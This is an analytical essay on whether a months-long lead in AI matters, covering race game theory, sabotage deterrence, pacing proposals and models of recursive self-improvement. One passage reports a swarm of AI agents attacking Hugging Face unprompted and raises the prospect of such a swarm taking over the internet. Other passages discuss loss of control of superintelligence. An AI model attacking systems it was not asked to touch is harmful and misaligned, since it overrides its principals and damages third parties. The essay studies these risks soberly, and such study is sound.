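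Suppliers of the strongest model and a weaker one can both grow at once, because customers value the difference in quality differently. If the strongest model costs 40 and the weaker one costs 5, a small business that values them at 70 and 50 gains 30 from the strongest and 45 from the weaker, so it is better off with the weaker one. A drug company that values them at 200 and 80 buys the strongest, because it gains 160 instead of 75. According to the summary, early entrants still benefit from habit and the cost of switching, but only while their products remain good enough.

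The economist Joshua Gans thinks some firm always comes to dominate the economy around a new technology, but he expects the next winner to be a firm that few people have in mind now. In the 1990s, regulators worried that telephone companies would control the internet because they owned the lines into people's homes. Google, which did not exist for much of that decade, won by making the internet's information easy to find. On this view, leading early gives a firm no special claim to winning.

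All of this concerns sales, and a country with a tenth of the world's AI customers could still have the only system that can disable an enemy's air defences.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the most developed argument that states should care less about being first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies, such as steam, electricity and computers, which can improve almost every industry. He argues that these technologies have shifted the balance of power mainly toward the country that spread them most widely through its economy, which was not always the country that invented them.

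One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States between about 1870 and 1914. Germany was ahead in new science-based industries such as chemicals, which histories of the period often emphasise, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from gun-making into sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, and common standards for parts such as screws let firms use one another's methods.

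The United States also had a larger population than Germany and far more land and raw materials, so it is hard to say how much of its rise came from spreading machinery. Ding argues more convincingly that inventing a technology does not guarantee such a rise. Masoud (2026), in *Diffuse and Democratize*, draws a similar lesson from Ding's account of electricity, which raised American productivity only decades after the dynamo was invented, once factories had reorganised and retrained their workers.

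Ding applied the theory to AI in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, published in September 2025. He argues that national security circles are preparing for a sprint to artificial general intelligence when the real contest is a marathon to put AI to use. If he is right, a six-month lead at the frontier matters little, because putting AI to use takes decades. But people who expect an intelligence explosion think the contest could end before most of that process has happened. History can't settle the disagreement, because none of the technologies Ding studied could do research.

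In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to expect AI to spread slowly too. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though both changed the world. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. A better method can appear suddenly, but a hospital or power company has to test a product, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Organisations hand over decisions more slowly when errors would be more dangerous.

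Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. A very capable model does not control factories, money or weapons unless people connect it to them. This distinction challenges the weakest step in the argument that a short lead is enough, which is the inference that a country with a better model will dominate others.

### Whether there is a race at all

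In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay for Lawfare, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reject the idea that AI development is a race. They argue that the contest to reach the Moon had a clear end, but in AI there will always be a next model. They also think that a leader's faster progress can speed up its followers. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. But o1's release in September 2024 proved that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model.

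Arbel and Tokson accept that a lead could last if its holder conquered the other side, destroyed its ability to do AI research or threatened it into permanent submission. They regard this as a war of domination that policymakers have hidden behind the word "winning". Their criticism of the word is fair, but they concede part of the argument, because Bostrom's concern was that a project with a large enough advantage could do such things.

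Their argument about recursive self-improvement is less convincing. They write that followers will catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves, unless self-improvement brings exponential growth. But, as in Schmidt's argument about slopes, exponential growth alone would widen the capability gap without lengthening the time lead.

Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society, does not reject the word but distinguishes four kinds of race.

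| Kind of race | How competitors win | What Graylin says about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simple race | By being first to a benchmark | The lead changes monthly and brings no lasting advantage |
| Arms race | By secrecy and by denying technology to rivals | The technology is too widespread and moves too fast to contain |
| Innovation race | By doing well over many rounds, with many winners | Examples include robotics and AI agents |
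| Platform race | By getting the most people to build on one's products | Examples include open models and cloud services |

Graylin thinks the United States is running the first two races while China increasingly competes in the last two, which he considers more valuable. He points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. He also notes that in April 2026, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. Price strongly affects that ranking, so the ranking is a poor guide to which models are the most capable.

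The platform race is hard to reconcile with an argument against winner-take-all contests, because single winners are most common among platforms. Developers write software for the system with the most users, and users choose the system with the most software. Arbel and Tokson avoid this problem by arguing that AI products have few such network effects. If Graylin is right that platforms decide the outcome, an early lead in adoption could be hard to reverse, and he says China may be gaining one.

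### Leads that have lasted

Arbel and Tokson name two technologies that have been hard to copy for decades: stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), an article in the journal *International Security*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that a follower can no longer copy them quickly, even with stolen designs.

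Gilli and Gilli compare two countries' attempts to match a rival's weapons. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new type of battleship, the *Dreadnought*, within a few years, because its existing steelworks and shipyards could make most of what it needed. China had a much harder time with stealth fighters, despite extensive espionage and access to a globalised economy. The American F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, and Gilli and Gilli judged the Chinese aircraft still inferior, partly because of its engines. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and has around 300,000 now. Engineers need experience from many projects to get them to work together, and they can't get that experience from stolen files.

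This is the best historical evidence against the view that leads always erode. It applies well to quantum computers but less well to AI models, which are much easier to steal in working order. An AI-guided weapon is somewhere in between, because a follower might match the software in months but need ten years to match the aircraft that carries it.

But complexity also delays the leader. A country that invents a better stealth fighter needs many years to build a fleet, so this kind of lead lasts a long time but is slow to use. Gilli and Gilli's work therefore supports the idea of lasting military superiority much more than the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

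### If AI speeds up its own adoption

Graylin cites the American armed forces as an example of slow adoption. They can take more than 12 months to approve a model for secret work, and reports suggest they planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. Graylin writes that China has far fewer such delays.

Slow adoption does not cancel a lead if both sides are equally slow. If each needs a year to put a new model into service, a leader that is three months ahead still has three months in which only its forces have it. What matters is the difference between the two delays:

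leader's exclusive use = time lead + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

If a country develops a capability three months before a follower but takes 12 months to adopt it, while the follower takes six, the follower will have it in service three months before the country that invented it.

The main reply to the sceptics is that AI could shorten these delays. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems that work like remote employees, which a company could add to its staff without redesigning its business. Such systems could also rewrite old software and prepare the evidence that regulators ask for. If AI cut both adoption times in the example by three quarters, to three months and 1.5 months, the frontier lead would matter again, because the leader would have the capability to itself for 1.5 months.

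AI would help followers as well as leaders. An AI system that could design jet engines could supply some of the experience that Gilli and Gilli think followers lack, and anyone could download it if it were an open-weight model. It could not conduct test flights or forge turbine blades, so it would help most with the parts of a weapon that are most like software.

### Which predictions 2026 has overtaken

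Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to far outperform human experts at few real-world intellectual tasks. The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026 count against this, because specialists had missed the weaknesses. AI also already speeds up AI research at the frontier, so any argument that treats this as a distant possibility is out of date. Arbel and Tokson wrote in May that diminishing returns were the norm. They may have been right about the long run, but capabilities have continued to advance quickly since then.

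The predictions about rivals have held up better. Graylin argued in the spring that any advantage in hacking would be very short-lived, because a second company's public model already matched the one that had caused alarm. In December two companies announced similar cryptographic discoveries together. But Graylin's estimate that China was two to three months behind may have been too low, because in October Schmidt put the gap at about six months.

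Adoption is also still slow. AI found the weaknesses in encryption within months, but the US government will need years to replace its encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace theirs much sooner. This may mean that organisations with the best AI can adapt faster, although a company also has far fewer old systems to replace than a government.

Faster progress does not by itself contradict the record of failed pioneers. A pioneer typically led its market for five years. If everyone, including followers, moved ten times as fast, that lead would last six months.

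## The case that racing for a lead defeats its own purpose

Sceptics who expect leads to erode think a country gains little by racing for one. Other critics accept that the first country with superintelligence could dominate the rest, and see this as a reason not to race.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that advocates of racing already make. The first is that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, know about this advantage and put their own survival first. They don't defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to risk war, loss of control over the AI, and the end of the winner's own democracy.

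### What the winner would have to survive

A government that expects a rival to become unbeatable has a reason to attack before that happens. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they aren't racing and the leader has no reason to hurry. The leader might keep its project secret, but the enormous data centres it needs are hard to hide. Or the rivals might hold off attacking because they think they can still win, but that requires a race so close that nobody can spare time for safety. Better security would stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the leader's work, but it would also make them more likely to attack.

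Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless software development. But Rendall and colleagues don't rule out an attack, since the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. They think one would be most likely if a rival could see that an intelligence explosion had begun. The danger of war therefore grows as more governments accept the argument for racing.

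Katzke and Futerman argue that the race makes people more likely to lose control of superintelligence, though they take no position on how likely that loss is overall. If AI improved gradually, rivals would stay close behind and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. A short lead is decisive only if capabilities jump very quickly, and that is when developers have the least time to learn how to control their systems. This argument applies directly to Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive.

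Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain how speed harms safety research. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping when a model fails them. Some dangers, such as misuse by whoever controls the AI, would remain even if every system did what its owners wanted.

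The last danger in *The Manhattan Trap* is that the few people who controlled a superintelligence could seize power in their own country. They would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Nuclear weapons don't let American presidents rule by decree, because such weapons are useless for governing one's own country. A superintelligence, however, could do the work of soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to join a coup. Racing increases the danger because the project has to be fast and secret, which leaves little room for legislators or the public to supervise it.

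### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Advocates of racing often reply that both sides might prefer restraint but neither can risk it, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the contest is a trust dilemma instead. The table shows one state's payoffs in each game, and its rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. The prisoner's dilemma figures come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's description of the racers' view.

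| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| The state races, its rival holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| The state holds back, its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing pays better whatever the rival does. It brings 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3. In the trust dilemma, racing still pays better against a rival that races, but holding back is worth 10 instead of 2 against a rival that also holds back. Either outcome is stable, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. (Katzke and Futerman's own table prints the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which doesn't fit their explanation.)

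Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is greater than 1/9, so it can be the better choice even for a government that strongly suspects its rival will race.

This result depends heavily on how bad losing is. A government that fears conquest might value the last row at −10 instead of 0. Holding back would then be worth 20p − 10, and p would have to be at least 58%. Katzke and Futerman assume that states consider being at an enemy's mercy as bad as extinction, so the second calculation seems closer to their premises than the first.

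Inspections can raise p. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, because satellites can see the largest data centres and no economy yet depends on such a system. But satellites can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a new model. Katzke and Futerman accept that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far fewer chips.

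Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by changing two numbers in the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1 because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring dominance. Racing and holding back then have the same payoff of 3 against a rival that holds back, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

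But with these numbers, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A government with the slightest doubt that its rival would hold back would therefore race. The case against racing depends on two further claims its proponents make, that cooperation brings extra benefits and that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. If the extra benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, holding back would be the better choice whenever the rival was more likely than not to do the same.

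### Why a small gap is the most dangerous

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled the conditions under which two self-interested states would race. They use four variables:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other.
- The winner's advantage, W, is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits.
- The cost of catastrophe, C, is how bad it would be to lose control of superintelligence, compared with a value of 1 for winning safely. Both states pay this cost, whichever of them built the system.
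- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how easily the state that is behind could still win.

In the model, each state can race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses causes no catastrophe but is less likely to win. The table applies the model's formulas to two equally capable states in a winner-take-all contest (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

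| What happens | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The state races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| The state pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 |

When C is 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both states race. Raising C to 3 turns it into a trust dilemma, in which they could agree to pause because they are more afraid of the AI, even though they are no friendlier to each other.

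Roussel and colleagues identify four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they might both race or both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses but the follower keeps racing. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The next table shows which world results from different values of C and the capability gap, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
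|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no gap) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 95% | never | never | C below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

Near-parity is dangerous whether two states are level or one is slightly ahead. Level states that distrust each other may race even if they think a catastrophe would be eight times as bad as winning would be good. If one state is slightly ahead, a race is the only stable outcome over a wider range of assumptions about how bad a catastrophe would be. The follower has little hope of winning unless it cuts corners, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to ignore that. A leader with a large advantage can pause and still expect to win, although the follower may gamble.

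A belief that the winner takes everything also encourages racing. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the value of C at which equal states can agree to pause drops from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling σ lowers it by about the same amount.

The model leaves out war and treats the contest as a single decision by two states that agree on C. A state that "pauses" in the model can still win, so the results support careful development more directly than they support a complete moratorium. Roussel and colleagues argue that the fear of losing control is growing, and cite letters from experts, new government safety institutes and opinion polls. But the polls are mostly American, and a stable pause would need China's leaders to share the fear.

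### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack to prevent a race, an approach it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would disrupt the project, first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. If every state expected this response, none would try to build it.

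Sabotage works best against short leads. An attack that delays the leader by three months erases a three-month lead but only slightly reduces a three-year one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this kind of deterrence could buy time but not last, because algorithms and chips would keep improving until developers no longer needed giant data centres that an enemy could find and attack. Deterrence might also become more dangerous. As laboratories improved their security, spies and hackers would fail more often, until only missiles were left. A government could then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a forbidden training run was under way. Deterrence also works only if every government that matters believes the threat. And each side would want AI systems that could outwit and police its rival, which might encourage the power-seeking that makes AI hard to control.

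Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also criticise MAIM in their essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. MAIM and the warning in *The Manhattan Trap* share a weakness, since both depend on states being willing to attack. If China wouldn't dare to bomb an American data centre, the threat can't deter an American project, but the project is also less likely to start a war.

### Two races against rivals who had dropped out

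Each of these arguments assumes that the rival is racing or soon will be. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, described two occasions when Americans wrongly believed this in the 2022 essay *Are you really in a race?*

The first was the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard and other refugee physicists urged the United States to build one because they feared that Germany would get there first. But Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, as the Manhattan Project was starting. The work continued even after Allied investigators found evidence of this in late 1944. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience.

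In the late 1950s, many American strategists believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, worked on nuclear war plans because he feared a surprise attack. By his later account, new intelligence in September 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had about 40. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Belfield concludes that people who think they are in a race should try hard to check whether they are, and should be wary when secrecy makes this difficult.

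The German bomb is a weaker example than it first looks, because the fear of it was reasonable at the start. Germany did have a uranium project in 1939, and nobody outside could be sure that it would fail. The mistake was to keep racing without finding out whether the fear was still justified.

Unlike the German bomb, Chinese competition in AI is real, and China's companies release strong models every few months. But a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate may be imaginary. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied the rhetoric of the race and considers this story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which would be odd for a country in an all-out race.

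Even if China isn't racing for superintelligence, its restraint is less reassuring than Germany's decision in 1942. Germany would have needed years to build reactors and uranium plants if it had changed its mind. China already has the laboratories, engineers and data centres, and its government could redirect them much more quickly. An imagined race can also become real. The Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles in 1961, but it reached parity with the United States over the following decade.

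The missile gap may be a better warning for quantum computing than for AI. Chinese companies publish many of their AI models, so anyone can test them. But the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission can only assume that China is hiding its best quantum work. American strategists with similarly little information about the Soviet Union once assumed it had missiles that didn't exist. The argument about losing control of AI doesn't apply to quantum computing, because a quantum computer that factors large numbers has no goals of its own.

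### Spending the lead on safety

A lead might still be worth having if the country that held it used it to slow down and work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the government cares enough about safety to give up part of its lead, and they see little sign that the US government does.

Dario Amodei turned the idea into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

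Under the plan, companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate limits on the pace of development, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. But Bauschard reports that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects.

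The lead is probably too short to provide the year or two that Amodei wanted. If Schmidt was right in October that China was about six months behind, slowing down by the whole lead would provide between a quarter and a half of that time, and the rest would have to come from an agreement with China. Using up the lead would also leave the two countries level just as their systems became most dangerous. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, rivals that are level can keep racing despite a fear of catastrophe that would stop them if one were ahead.

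In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. One is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model can help improve the next one. He still rejected a complete pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". Using the group's forecasting model, Lifland estimates that the waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown.

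Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how difficult it is to make superintelligence safe. If that takes a year or two of extra work, a six-month lead leaves time for a useful part of it. But if it takes many years, no lead that anyone claims to have would be long enough, even if racing extended it slightly.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that American compute, about nine times China's, is a more important advantage than a few months of research. According to Parrack, a leading American laboratory may have about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. At that speed, a laboratory that had used up a six-month lead could rebuild it in about seven months. Slowing down might not even lose any time overall, because accidents and forced pauses have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

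The estimate of 1.9 is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's account of a shrinking lead, but copying could explain the difference. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal models or train its own on their outputs, and wants laboratories to use the extra time to improve their security.

### If the rival does not slow down

Supporters of racing ask what happens if the United States slows down and China doesn't. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) endorses President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, points out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after a public call for a ban. In May 2026, only four months before the first pacing essay, Amodei's own company,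 Anthropic, wrote that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid squandering their advantage.

In a trust dilemma, racing is the better choice against a rival that is certain to race, which supports the racers on this point. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% risk of losing control of it. If the United States stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build one instead. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

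The answer can change if extinction is worse than domination. Suppose a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of losing control. The United States should then hold back if it considers extinction more than about 2.25 times as bad as Chinese domination. The example also treats China's choice as fixed, but critics of racing argue that American restraint would make a Chinese project less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if its rival will race no matter what, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. Lifland argues that if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, the United States should resume development as slowly as it can without losing, and try to slow China down.

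Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. For Bauschard, a lead matters when it lets one side do something specific that the other can't prevent, such as a cyberattack it can't detect. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey its government. That seems unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei expects Chinese projects to run the same risk and says military domination might follow if they avoid it.

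A larger American lead might not make the United States safer either. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that China might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. China could see the lead as a sign that its time to act was running out.

China might also slow down without agreeing to. *America First*, an essay on open models, suggests that slowing American laboratories would probably slow open models elsewhere too. This is plausible for developers that learn from American models, but much less so for a Chinese laboratory that makes its own discoveries. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

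Some preparation for an agreement has begun. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a think tank, recommends using the official dialogue on AI between the two countries to prepare ways to check that each side complies with an agreement.

The fear that China won't slow down is a much better argument against a long pause by one country than against small precautions. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout the transition would delay the main milestones by two to four weeks. A country six months ahead would keep most of its lead after that delay, even if China didn't slow down at all. A delay of many years would need China's agreement, or some way of holding China back for as long.

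## Whether AI that does AI research widens the gap

A two-week delay matters little to a leader while AI improves at a steady pace. It would matter far more if AI had begun to speed up its own development. This possibility is the main reason to think a short lead matters more in AI than elsewhere. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Dario Amodei's claim that, because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

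The claim that AI research done by AI widens the gap combines two effects. The leader's systems might become better than the follower's by a growing factor, and the follower might need longer to catch up. Accelerating growth by itself produces only the first effect.

### A fixed lead on an accelerating curve

When capability grows at a steady rate, a fixed lead in time gives the leader a fixed ratio of capability over its rivals. If capability doubles every six months, a leader six months ahead always has systems twice as capable.

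Growth that feeds on itself behaves differently. A simple way to write it is

dA/dt = A^(1+k)

where A is capability, t is time, and k measures how strongly higher capability speeds up further progress. If k is zero, growth is exponential. If k is above zero, the growth rate rises as capability rises, and the solution is A = (k(T − t))^(−1/k), which runs to infinity at a finite date T. A follower on the same curve with a time lag of d has the capability that the leader had at t − d. The leader's advantage is therefore

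ratio = ((T + d − t)/(T − t))^(1/k)

With k = 0.5 and a lag of half a year, the ratio one year before T is (1.5/1)², or 2.25.

| Time before T | Leader's advantage if growth is exponential | Leader's advantage if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 2.25 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 9 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 49 times |

The follower is six months behind in every cell of this table, but when research accelerates, those six months amount to a much larger gap in capability.

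No real process can grow to infinity. Chips can perform only so many operations, new models take time to train, and some improvements have low limits. For example, low-level chip code that runs at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They expect AI to help with some parts of model-building much more than others, causing "growth spurts" that end when the other parts limit further progress.

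A ceiling on capability makes the leader's advantage temporary. Suppose growth follows the formula until capability is 100 times what it was a year before T, and then stops. The leader reaches the ceiling about five weeks before T, when its systems are 36 times as good as the follower's. Three months later its systems are 12 times as good, and after six months the two sides are equal. The leader's systems are at least twice as good for about five and a half of those six months, which gives it a real but brief opportunity.

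All these ratios assume that capability is a single number. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no existing scale of capability has the equal steps of a thermometer, so "36 times as capable" has no fixed meaning. A ratio is easier to interpret when it compares something countable, such as how many copies of an AI researcher a laboratory can run on the same chips. Economists who study recursive self-improvement mostly work with a quantity of this kind, software efficiency, which is how much a developer gets out of a given amount of compute.

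### Whether research pays for more research

Even if AI systems did all of the research, k could still be zero or negative. Better software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, but researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson summarised the balance between these effects in one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of research produces twice as many AI researchers, just enough to complete the next doubling in the same time. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more if r is below 1.

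The link between r and k comes from the usual economic model of research, dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β), where A is now software efficiency and R is research effort. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, so dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β). This makes k equal to λ − β, which is positive only if r is above 1. If nobody duplicates work, λ is 1 and k is 1 − 1/r.

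*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the main estimates of r. They include one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden for Forethought, one by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The last column gives the value of k that each central estimate implies if nobody duplicates work.

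| Estimate | Evidence | r (range) | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | 1 to 4 | 0 to 0.75 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 0.17 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | −0.20 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 0.47 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 0.21 |
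| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | 0.07 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The size of the gap also depends on how far above 1 the true value is. The next table assumes that AI already does all the research, that capability now doubles every six months, and that the follower is six months behind.

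| | r = 1 | r = 1.07 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage now | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 1.8 times |
| After 12 months | 2.0 times | 2.1 times | 4.5 times |
| After 16 months | 2.0 times | 2.2 times | 31 times |
| Time until the curve runs to infinity | never | 11 years | 17 months |

If r is 1.07, progress accelerates without limit in the model, but a follower would hardly notice the difference for several years. The argument that a lead of months is decisive holds only if r is closer to 2 or something else accelerates progress.

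Tadepalli also disputes the assumption that a large number of AI researchers can make up for low quality. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and AI has to get cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do while also taking over new ones quickly enough that the tasks left to humans don't slow down the rest.

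The tasks that still need humans can greatly limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks in unlimited quantities, so all the human researchers move to the remaining 10%. If more work on one task can't make up for less on another, research output rises at most tenfold. If it partly can, to the degree Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370-fold. Nobody has measured well how much one task can make up for another.

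Tadepalli estimates how fast AI takes over new tasks using tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Task length is measured by the hours a skilled human would need, and the length that models can complete half the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. On Tadepalli's assumptions, each doubling lets AI take over 60% of the work that only humans could do before. That is comfortably fast enough to support the result, but the result is less certain when it comes to running cost. This cost fell about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold, and these rates are so close that a small error in either could reverse the result.

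Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the data are poor and come from different periods. Nearly half the uncertainty comes from the rate at which AI becomes more efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already speeds up research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measure capability with Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate that doubling the efficiency of training methods adds about 4.5 points. They set r, the returns to research effort, at 1, so the acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points make research about twice as productive, a gain of roughly 15% per point.

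The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. That works out to a gain of about 9% per point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably an overestimate. They also think the gain per point is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

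The two results are compatible because Tadepalli projects where current rates of improvement would eventually lead, while Cunningham and colleagues measure how strong the effect has been so far. The effect could be too weak today and strong enough in a year or two.

### Whether AI researchers run out of experiments

A laboratory needs compute to test its ideas. If AI gave it a million extra researchers but no extra chips, most of them might be left waiting to run experiments. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of the model but calls them one of the biggest potential obstacles.

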